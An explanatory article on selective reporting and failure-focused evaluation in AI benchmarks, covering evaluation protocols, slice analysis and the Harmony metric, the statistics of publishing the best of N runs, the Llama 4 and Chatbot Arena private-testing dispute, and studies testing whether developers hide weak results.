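# Selective reporting and failure-focused evaluation in AI benchmarks

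## What a benchmark score reports and what it hides

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. An item may be a chemistry question, a bug to fix in a real program, or a request the model should refuse. When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark results, mostly percentages, and customers, journalists and governments read the table as a summary of what the model can do.

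Someone chooses which results go into a table of benchmark scores. If they publish some results and withhold others because of how the results turned out, that is selective reporting. Most scores in such a table are also averages, which show how often a model succeeds but not what kinds of input it fails on. Some researchers address this second problem with failure-focused evaluation, in which they build tests to find a model's weaknesses.

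### From test items to a published table

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four answer options each, is among the simplest benchmarks. The evaluator sends the model each question with instructions on how to reply, extracts the chosen letter from the reply and checks it against the answer key. The share of correct letters is the aggregate score. An aggregate score is a single number, usually an average, that summarises a model's results over all items in a benchmark.

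Each of those steps involves a decision. NAAIMES, a network in which nine countries and the European Union pool their work on testing AI, calls these decisions the "evaluation protocol" in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They cover which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses.

The choice of items matters most here because it determines how much each kind of question counts in the average. Benchmark builders are often vague at this stage. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues report that about half of the papers in their review of more than 400 benchmarks did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure. An evaluator may also run only part of a benchmark. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers,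 OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, because of infrastructure trouble. That reason is unrelated to the scores, so this was not selective reporting. But the full score remains uncertain, since a model that solved 70% of the 477 problems could score anywhere from about 67% to 71% on all 500.

The model version is also less obvious than it sounds, because many companies can host the same open model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on several open models through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut replies short or returned nothing, and Epoch counted persistent technical errors as wrong answers in that comparison.

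Settings add more variation. The default "temperature", which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, ranges from 0 to 1 across common implementations of GPQA-Diamond, and the wording of the prompt differs too. When Epoch AI varied both with one model, the average moved between 74% and 80%, which is within the range of chance on 198 questions. Settings matter more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. Changing only the scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and instructions, shifted results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Engineers at Anthropic found that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Their system stopped any task as soon as it exceeded its allotted computing resources. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure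 errors, most of them unrelated to whether the model could do the work.

When a model gets several attempts at an item, the evaluator has to decide how to combine them. If a model solves a problem half the time, its expected score is 0.5 when the evaluator averages its attempts, and about 0.97 when the evaluator gives credit if any of five attempts succeeds. Both methods are legitimate, but they measure different things, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone which one the evaluator used.

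Finally, whoever publishes the results chooses which benchmarks, rival models, and runs to include. Reporting only the best of many runs inflates a score even when every run was honest, for statistical reasons explained in the next section. Most of the other choices are innocent, and the conventions for making and disclosing them are new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

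Benchmarks also have faults that are separate from the failures of the models they test. For example, a benchmark may let developers run the test as often as they like. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 such faults.

### Errors, slices and failure modes

One wrong answer is weak evidence about a model, because replies vary from run to run and the model may get the same item right next time. A failure mode is a kind of error that a model makes repeatedly on inputs that share a describable feature. For example, a model might miscalculate drug doses whenever the question gives the patient's weight in pounds. An evaluator who suspected this could score all the items with weights in pounds separately. A subset of items that share a feature and have their own score is called a slice.

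A slice is part of the test, while a failure mode is a property of the model, and either can easily occur without the other. A slice of four items may score badly by chance, and evaluators won't create a slice for pounds and kilograms unless they have thought of it. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs, where they may notice misread instructions, formatting errors or quiet refusals that are not visible in the average, and to sort their findings into categories so that they can track patterns across runs.

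### Two models with the same average

Take a benchmark of 1,000 items, of which 900 are common cases and 100 are rare ones.

| | Common cases (900) | Rare cases (100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% (45 wrong) | 45% (55 wrong) | 90% |
| Model B | 90% (90 wrong) | 90% (10 wrong) | 90% |

Each model makes 100 mistakes, and a published table would show a tie.

A buyer who sees only the tie can't tell which model suits their business, because that depends on how often they meet rare cases. Model B will score 90% on any mix of these cases. Model A will score 95% minus half a percentage point for every percentage point of rare cases. A company that meets rare cases 2% of the time would get 94% from model A and should probably buy it. For a company that meets them 30% of the time, model A drops to 80% and is clearly the worse purchase. Buyers need the two slice scores to make this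 calculation.

An average score alone doesn't show a developer which mistakes to work on first. More than half of model A's mistakes are in the rare cases, which make up a tenth of the items, so an engineer would start there. Raising accuracy on those cases to 90% would lift the average to 94.5%. Model B's mistakes are spread across rare and common cases in proportion to their numbers, so its engineers would have to look for some other pattern. Bean and colleagues remark that exploring failure cases is often the most informative part of a benchmark paper, partly because it points to ways of improving training.

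The average may be the wrong statistic for a regulator. If the rare cases are patients with an uncommon disease, model A gets most of them wrong. If a mistake on a rare case does ten times the harm of a mistake on a common one, model A's errors add up to 595 units of harm and model B's to 190. NAAIMES recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. On the worst slice, model A scores 45% and model B scores 90%.

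### How uneven real models are

The example is invented, and real models might be closer to B than to A. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a way to measure this, called Harmony, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a benchmark's average represents its parts well.

They first divide the benchmark into subdomains. Most benchmarks come without suitable labels, so they compare the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs on each pair of questions, and a clustering algorithm groups the questions that the model treats alike. Next they compute the model's accuracy aᵢ on each subdomain and convert its distance from the overall average μ into a closeness score:

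Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

Here b is a yardstick based on how widely the subdomain accuracies spread. K equals 1 for a subdomain exactly at the average and shrinks towards 0 as the subdomain moves away from it in either direction. They multiply each K by the subdomain's share of the items, rescale the products so that they sum to 1, and call the results pᵢ. Harmony is the entropy of these numbers (a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread), divided by the largest value it could take with k subdomains:

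H = −(1 / log k) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With the common and rare cases as the two subdomains, Harmony is about 0.17 for model A and about 0.47 for model B, so it distinguishes the two models. But model B scores below 0.5 even though it performs equally well on both subdomains, because nine tenths of the items are of one kind. A low value can therefore come from uneven performance or from an uneven mix of items. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend this, since either one makes the average a poor guide to broad competence, but finding out which one caused a low value requires checking the scores for each subdomain.

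They applied the measure to 36 open models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that Harmony varied a good deal between benchmarks. They then removed overly similar items, more of them from benchmarks with low Harmony, to see whether average scores would change. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, stayed fairly stable. Accuracy on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, shifted substantially, often by a statistically significant amount. Removing more items could by itself shift a score further, and the paper analyses this effect separately.

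An overall score can hide large differences between topics. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 58.8% on the college physics part of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. It answered every question in the solid-state physics group correctly, but only 11.8% of those in a group labelled "physics phenomena and application" (2 of about 17). It also beat the larger Qwen3-14B on special relativity, 71.4% to 57.1%, despite trailing it by almost 11 points overall. That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the relativity group has only about 14 questions and the gap is two answers.

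In college biology, the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised the average score from 68.1% to 82.6%, but molecular and cellular biology did not improve (73.9% before, 71.7% after). The smallest model in that family had the highest Harmony, 0.951, but it scored only 47.2% and was about equally poor at everything, so high Harmony does not mean that a model performs well. As models grew, Harmony tended to fall in the Qwen and Llama families and to rise in Gemma and OLMo.

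Grouping questions by the model's own behaviour might itself create unevenness, for example by putting the questions that confuse it together. Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the analysis with groups based only on the text of the questions, and the new Harmony values correlated with the old ones at 0.90, which largely addresses this concern. The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and all of them are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. The study therefore shows that averages can conceal this much, but not how much they conceal for the models that most people now use.

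### Publishing everything and looking for failures

Whether a developer publishes all its results and whether the test looks for failures are separate questions, but people who complain about benchmark tables can easily confuse them.

Suppose the developer of model A ran the 1,000-item benchmark once, ran nothing else, and published the 90% along with the exact prompt, model version and settings. Readers still would not know about the 45%, even though the developer withheld no score. Publishing the model's answer to every item would help a lot, since anyone could then score the rare cases separately. (NAAIMES considers summary statistics insufficient on their own and asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, but not all logs that are kept are published.) Even this works only if the benchmark contains enough of the relevant items. If some kind of case makes up 1% of a 198-question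 test, the test has about two examples of it, which are too few to estimate a failure rate even if every answer is published. Evaluators would need to collect more cases of that kind.

A test built to find failures is just as open to selective reporting as any other. A developer could run its new model on ten categories of known weakness and publish only the three that improved, while a critic could run the same ten and publish only the worst. Every published number would be accurate, but readers would get the wrong idea of the model. Requiring evaluators to publish all results would restore the missing categories, but it wouldn't help a buyer who needs the model to handle rare cases that the test never included.

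## How choosing which results to publish distorts them

Selective reporting can involve choosing which benchmarks, model versions, repeated runs, settings or rivals to report, or whether to publish at all. Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 is an example of several of these.

### What a developer can choose

The simplest choice is to leave out benchmarks on which the model does badly. Llama 4 did well on standard tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics, and Meta advertised that the smaller model, Scout, could take in 10 million tokens (word fragments) at once. But The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) also covered a test by Fiction.live of how well models understand long stories. At 120,000 tokens, Scout scored 15.6% and the larger Maverick 28.1%, against 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fiction.live is independent of Meta, so this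 isn't evidence that Meta hid a bad result, but including these scores in the launch table would have considerably changed readers' impression of the models.

A developer can also test several versions of a model and report the best. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, Meta entered an "experimental" version of Maverick that took second place. The standard Maverick, which anyone could download, ranked 32nd when tested shortly afterwards. The difference in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly equal scores. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun has also said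 he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

The same model scores slightly differently each time someone tests it, and a developer can publish only the highest score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by entering two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena. One scored 1052 and the other scored 1069. Publishing only the higher score would have gained them 17 points without any change to the model.

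Settings include the rule for marking answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, at first gave Llama 4 no credit for multiple-choice replies in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Scout rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's overall index and Maverick from 49 to 50. The firm made that correction openly, but a developer who tries both rules in private and reports the higher score is selecting. Another setting is how much effort the model spends on each answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many of the models it added in 2026 with the effort level in the name, such as "gpt-6-astra-max". Readers can see which level was used, but they may not learn how the same model does at a lower one.

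The choice of competing models matters because readers mostly use these tables to rank models. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, compares an early version of Behemoth, Meta's largest Llama 4 model, with six others. On multiple benchmarks, Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro but trailed OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would therefore rank first in a table with only the first three models and last in one with only the other three.

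Finally, a developer can keep a result to itself. Chatbot Arena tests unreleased models and sends the scores privately to their developers. By about its second anniversary, it had run more than 300 of these tests and evaluated more than 400 public models, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. Some of the private tests were probably of models that later joined the public list, so the number of scores that stayed private is unknown.

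### Contamination and fabrication

After the Llama 4 launch, a rumour spread that Meta had trained the models on test items. Researchers call this contamination, which is a different fault from selective reporting. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied the rumour outright, and LeCun's remarks about swapping models between benchmarks don't support it. Fabrication, which means reporting a number that no run produced, is a third fault.

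Selective reporting, contamination and fabrication need different remedies. If a developer has published only some of its results, publishing the rest corrects the distortion. That would not fix contamination, because the scores would still be too high, so an evaluator would have to write new questions. Exposing a fabricated score requires rerunning the same model with the same settings.

Developers can also train on material that merely resembles the test, which is harder to classify. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model three times, with Chatbot Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. Another AI model then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, went from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%,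 so the extra skill did not carry over. Some of the site's prompts recur word for word (7.3% of those from December 2024 came up again in January 2025), but most of the gain on ArenaHard probably comes from learning what such prompts and good answers to them look like.

### The best of N results

Suppose a developer tests N versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Treat the scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

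With two scores a and b, the higher one equals their average plus half the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The average of the two scores has expected value μ. Their difference, a − b, is normal with mean zero and standard deviation √2 × σ. The expected absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected distance between the scores is 2σ/√π. The better score exceeds the average by half that distance, so a developer who tests twice and reports the better score gains σ/√π, or about 0.56 standard deviations, on average.

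For larger N, let F(x) be the probability that one score is at most x. The highest score is at most x only if all N scores are, which has probability F(x)ᴺ. Singh and colleagues use this to show that the expected gain is

E[max] − μ = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)ᴺ) dx

F(x)ᴺ is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the gain is positive whenever scores vary. For normal draws, the gain is c(N)σ, where c(N) depends only on N.

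| Scores to choose from (N) | Expected gain c(N), in standard deviations | Gain if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

Much of the gain comes from the first few tries. Going from 10 versions to 20 adds only a third of a standard deviation.

### How much of the gain is real

Some of this gain may be genuine, because the versions may really differ in quality and the highest scorer is more likely to be one of the good ones. To separate the two parts, write each observed score as μ + t + m. Here t is the version's real difference from the average, with variance T, and m is measurement noise, with variance M. If the two are independent, observed scores have variance T + M and the winner's expected gain is

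c(N) × √(T + M)

The developer sees only the sum t + m. If t and m are normally distributed, t makes up on average a share T/(T + M) of that sum, however large the sum is, and m makes up the rest. When someone retests the winner, t stays the same but m is drawn again and averages zero, so on average a share M/(T + M) of the gain disappears.

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, and the real differences and the noise both have a standard deviation of 10 points, so T and M are both 100. Observed scores then have a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.1 points. The winner's expected lead over the average version is 1.87 times that, or about 26 points, and half of that lead comes from noise. On a retest, the winner should score about 13 points above the average version.

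If a developer reruns one unchanged model, T is zero and the whole gain comes from noise. With a spread of 2 percentage points between runs, the best of ten scores would overstate the model's performance by about 3 points. If the test had almost no noise, the highest-scoring version would be the best one, and its score would be accurate. But even a real gain only means that the version would do well again on the same benchmark, and it may be no better at anything else.

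### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena was the subject of a public dispute about exactly this split. Its operators, who later renamed it LMArena and then Arena, convert visitors' votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from paired contests. Leaving ties aside, a model with score Rᵢ beats a model with score Rⱼ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

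A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, which is 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6.3 at 3,000.

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a script that collected about 150 contests a day and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, 27 private models answered Meta or Llama. Google had 10 and Amazon 7, and the team found none from academic labs. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had 16 more from Meta. These answers can be wrong (some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT), and a few of the 27 models answered only once or twice, but the total is probably about right.

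The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not check whether Meta published the best of the 27 versions. The versions may also have been successive improvements, in which case the formula for independent draws fits them badly.

The researchers estimated the possible benefit by simulation, giving the versions an average true score of 1200. In the original paper, testing 10 versions gained about 100 points, a figure that remains in one of the revised paper's summary boxes. In the revised simulation, which models individual votes, testing 20 versions gains about 50 points. Both results depend mostly on how widely the versions differ, which the researchers had to assume. Dividing each gain by c(N) gives a standard deviation of about 65 points for the original result and about 27 for the revised one.

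They also ran two small experiments on the live site. In the first, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so the intervals overlap heavily. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two copies of one model should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable.

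The second experiment used two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference, although these intervals also overlap slightly. The paper describes the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those obtained. If that means the researchers picked the widest gap from several results, that selection exaggerates the difference. Even if they didn't, one pair is weak evidence of how much the versions of other companies' models differ.

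### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the estimate of 100 points because the original plot showed the maximum of a growing number of normal draws. The researchers had chosen the variance themselves, so the estimate reflected that choice rather than anything about the site. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation confused real differences in quality between versions with luck in the measurement. If versions differ in quality and a developer picks the best, the benchmark has worked as intended. Only the luck is a bias, and LMArena put it at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

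LMArena also argued that this remaining bias fades because the site keeps collecting votes from new users after a model's release, and those votes played no part in choosing the winner. The intervals for the identical copies overlap, as one should expect when the same model is tested twice. LMArena complained that the paper had left these intervals out, and the revised version includes them.

A developer also could not simply advertise its highest private score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, quotes the operators: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." The operators also denied favouritism, saying that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for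 OpenAI or xAI. They promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, they would mark its score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, while LMArena was defending its own product.

### Which points survive

LMArena is right about the size of the illusory part. The revised paper calculates the effect for identical versions separately and gets 17.7 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. But it uses an approximation, σ√(2 ln N), that gives too high a result for so few versions. The table's multiplier of 2.25 gives about 14 points, close to LMArena's 11.

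The paper also gives an example in which the versions really differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and reports a bias of about 56 points that remains however many votes come in. With the exact multiplier, the figure is about 47. Noise accounts for only 9% of the variance, so it produces about 4 of the 47 points. The rest reflects real differences between versions, at least as Arena voters judge them, so calling it bias is misleading.

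The operators' rule about publishing only the released model's score is a much weaker defence, because a developer can see the private scores of all its versions and then release the one that scored highest. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, made this objection at the time and asked the site to show how many versions each developer had tried and what they scored. In the example with 20 versions, a developer would launch about 26 points ahead of an equally good rival that tested only one, and readers couldn't tell that half the lead was luck.

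New votes dilute a lucky score only gradually if the old votes still count. LMArena's reply describes listing models after 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing", which suggests that the old votes did count. A model with 3,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from after would then keep 60% of its illusory gain when its "provisional" mark came off. If that gain was 11 points, as LMArena estimates, between 6 and 7 would remain. That matters little to someone choosing a chatbot, but it can change the order at the top, where scores are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could be enough to change which model ranked first. They searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so removing votes at random would matter far less.

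Retesting also can't remove an advantage that exists only on Chatbot Arena. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Under the site's "style control", which adjusts for features such as length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. New voters with the same tastes would have kept rewarding that style. LMArena acknowledged a problem in this case and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference.

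Each side is partly right about whether the practice was secret. Willison (2024) quoted the policy on anonymous testing of unreleased models a year before the dispute, so that testing was publicly known. But LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which implies that the existing policy did not. Smaller developers could easily have missed that this was allowed.

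### What Arena requires now

LMArena (2025) included the promised mark in its *Leaderboard Policy* of May 27, with the thresholds of more than 10 models and 2,000 new votes. In September 2025 it introduced a broader mark. The leaderboard now labels a score "preliminary" whenever developers tested the model anonymously before release, even if they tested only one version. The label stays until "enough" new votes arrive, but the policy no longer specifies how many that is.

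Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026), still lets developers test several versions of a model, subject to the system's constraints. Arena sends them the results privately, and they can withdraw a version during testing. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions and does not require Arena to publish how many were tested or how the others scored. The minimum for listing a model is 1,000 votes, "typically more". At that minimum, the noise in a score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 20 identical versions would gain about 20 points by luck.

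Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which is undated but apparently later, keeps these rules. Both texts also address the Llama 4 problem for models that Arena lists shortly before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Neither text specifies whether the final score includes votes from before release. Arena has discarded early votes at least once. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, but gave no reason in the changelog.

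Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, suggesting three at a time. A limit of three would help less than it seems, because the best of three normal draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, nearly half the gain from taking the best of 20. Developers could also test successive batches of three. Publishing every version's score would be more useful, since readers could count the attempts and estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck.

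## The case against selective reporting and how strong its evidence is

The Arena dispute showed that a developer can gain by testing privately and publishing its best result. It left open how common selective reporting is and whether it does much harm. People who object to the practice usually rely on four claims:

1. Readers treat published results as representative of all the results.
2. Whether a result appears in public depends on how it turned out.
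3. Readers cannot correct for results they do not see.
4. People therefore make worse decisions about which models to buy, study or regulate.

The argument depends on all four. For example, if readers already discounted launch tables by the right amount, selective reporting would not mislead them, however common it was.

### How readers take published scores

Lawrence Chan wrote in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that people tend to take developers' announcements seriously, using the scores to decide which company is ahead and often which model to use. Chan gives the example of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic launched with a comparison to scores OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released the improved GPT-4 Turbo. Many readers concluded that Opus was significantly better than the GPT-4 then on sale, but GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on more than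 half of the benchmarks for which both models had results.

Journalists may pass this impression on. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) cites an analysis by Rasmus Nielsen, who found that news coverage of AI often takes the industry's claims at face value. It also cites a study of three newspapers that found less hype than Nielsen's finding would suggest.

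None of this measures what buyers believe. A company about to spend a lot of money on a model probably knows that a launch announcement is advertising, and may well run its own tests. A survey could ask buyers how they expect a model to do on benchmarks missing from its launch table, but neither Chan nor Baack and colleagues ran such a survey. If sceptical readers mark down every table by the same amount, they also unfairly penalise a developer that published everything.

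### Which results reach the announcement

Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in their release announcements in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases. Of these, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers had created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

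These figures show that models are hard to compare, but they don't show that anyone hid a bad score. A company with a new speech model and a company with a new coding agent have little reason to run the same tests. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so developers with releases early in the year couldn't have used many of them. Developers also drop old benchmarks once every good model scores near the top. But the figures would look much the same if every developer had run all 231 benchmarks and published its best few. Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that the announcements reflect everything developers test internally, but their data contain no unpublished scores, so they can't tell whether developers hid bad results or just ran different tests.

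Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the more technical documents published with many models, because they wanted to study what companies advertise to the public. A score missing from an announcement may therefore be in the model card. This matters for their finding that none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, harm or safety. As the researchers acknowledge, developers usually put those results in model cards, so the finding is about what companies emphasise.

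To show that developers concealed weak results, someone would have to run released models on the benchmarks their developers skipped and check whether the models did worse than their other scores would predict.

Academic papers are easier to check because other researchers can repeat the comparisons. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research on solving the equations that describe moving fluids. Engineers normally use standard numerical methods, and many researchers hope machine learning can solve the equations faster. Of 82 papers that compared the two, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, 4 claimed that it did worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed results.

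McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 papers that reported beating a standard method had made a fair comparison. A standard method can run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer, so they required papers to compare the new and standard methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. They also required the standard method to be efficient for the problem. At least 60 of the 76 papers broke one or both rules. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, it beat the new method in seven.

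Weak baselines could have produced most of the 76 wins, so the wins alone are not strong evidence of many unpublished losses. A researcher who compares against a slow baseline can report a win where a fair comparison would have shown a loss, which leaves no loss to hide. There is also some evidence of missing losses. McGreivy and Hakim judged 14 of the winning comparisons to be fair. Even if all six papers without a win were also fair, machine learning would have won 14 of 20 published fair comparisons, but it won at most three of the ten comparisons that they repeated. The ten were not a random sample (all had used weak baselines, and most were highly cited), so the contrast is only suggestive.

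Psychology provides a more direct comparison because some of its journals accept "Registered Reports", agreeing to publish a study before anyone knows the result. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study by Anne Scheel and others in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the 52-point gap, but probably not all of it.

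There is good evidence that results influence what academics publish. AI companies have a similar incentive to report selectively, and their launch announcements aren't peer reviewed, but the evidence that they do so is mostly indirect.

### Two tests that found little

Researchers have twice tested AI developers' scores for distortion and found no statistically significant sign of it, though each test could detect only certain kinds.

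The more ambitious one is by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put models and benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that model m's score on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

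They then took 19 recent benchmarks. Major AI labs had published scores on nine and, as far as the researchers could find, none on the other ten. The researchers estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group. If labs trained their models towards the benchmarks they report, or if the industry reported only benchmarks that make its models look good, the estimates from the nine should be higher.

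They did look more capable, by 0.12 units on average, which is two to three months of progress at the frontier. To find out whether chance could explain this, Ho and colleagues repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random. Random groups often produced gaps as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the grouping made no difference.)

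With so few benchmarks, only a large effect would have been statistically significant. Based on the average p-value of 0.22, the gap would have needed to be very roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress.

The grouping rule is a more serious limitation. A benchmark counted as reported if any one of eight labs had ever published a score on it. Suppose Google published a good score on some benchmark and OpenAI withheld a bad one. The benchmark would go into the reported group, and if an outsider had measured OpenAI's bad score, it would actually pull that group's estimate down. The test could have caught a whole industry avoiding certain benchmarks. It could not have caught each company skipping the ones it does badly on, which is the more common accusation. (Google DeepMind, one of the eight labs, funded the work and employs two of the five authors.)

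In the other test, Epoch AI checked published scores directly by running the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond on one model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
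| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch's standard errors run from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to inflate its score by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant.

Excluding Mistral, six of the seven published scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. Epoch's standard errors are large enough that this too could be chance. But those errors are about the size expected with only 198 questions, and the developers and Epoch used the same 198, so much of that uncertainty should cancel out when their scores are compared. A small, consistent difference could therefore be real and still fall within the standard errors. It might have an innocent cause, such as developers knowing which settings suit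 their own models, and a one-point gap would matter to few buyers.

Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, the only such omission in the data. Epoch filled the gap with a score from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. One example proves very little, and the model is the oldest of the eight, but its score is by far the lowest in the table.

Published scores sometimes fail to replicate. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, point to an early Gemini model for which Google reported 71.8% on MMLU, while outside researchers got 65.2%. Still, Epoch's result fits Chan's view that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct. The evidence suggests that developers mostly publish accurate numbers, but it provides almost no information about which numbers they leave out.

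### What readers can work out for themselves

Suppose a developer compares its model with a rival on ten benchmarks. The models are equally good on average, but the difference between their scores varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the six most favourable comparisons, its model will appear to lead by about 3 points. Its table will look like one from a developer who runs six benchmarks, publishes all of them, and has a model that really does lead by 3 points. A reader who knew that the first developer had run ten benchmarks could subtract the 3 points, but the table doesn't show how many were run.

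Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the other four, but could not tell from the announcement.

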